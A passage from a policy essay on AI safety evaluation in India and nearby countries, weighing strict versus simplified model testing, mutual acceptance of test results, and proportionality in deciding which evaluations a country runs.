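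A government that wants to attract AI companies or save money on testing could call almost any weak test an adaptation to local conditions. India's guidelines favour responsible innovation over "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces a shift in the focus of international AI summits from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

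In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) respond to the criticism that India moved away from addressing the risks of advanced models. Balaraman Ravindran co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. The critics have a point about biology, though, because few of the region's initiatives address misuse directly.

Institutions don't follow standards they cannot meet. Suppose a strict review catches 90% of dangerous projects, but only 20% of institutions can carry it out. If dangerous projects are spread evenly across institutions, the strict review catches 18% of them. A simpler review that catches 60% and that 70% of institutions can manage would catch 42%. The best option is to require the strict review at the 20% that are capable of it and the simpler one at the 50% that can manage only that, which would catch 48%. Uneven capacity therefore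 justifies a simpler review only at institutions that cannot carry out the strict one.

The chemical testing system is evidence against taking the reply too far. India, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand met the same standards as richer countries, and in return other countries accept their test data. Institutions that evaluate AI don't yet get a similar benefit for meeting a standard, so a strict one may need funding and training to work.

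Proportionality also limits adaptation. Under the approach of Mougan and colleagues, an evaluation must be informative enough before anyone considers its cost, so a test that could not detect a dangerous ability fails however cheap it is. A country can legitimately choose to run only a few tests itself, as long as it is open about which ones it did not run. In the invented programme, the unit's report on a leading foreign model might rely on foreign results for capability, give its own results for safeguards in the local language, and mark the model's use of biological tools as "not tested" instead of "safe".
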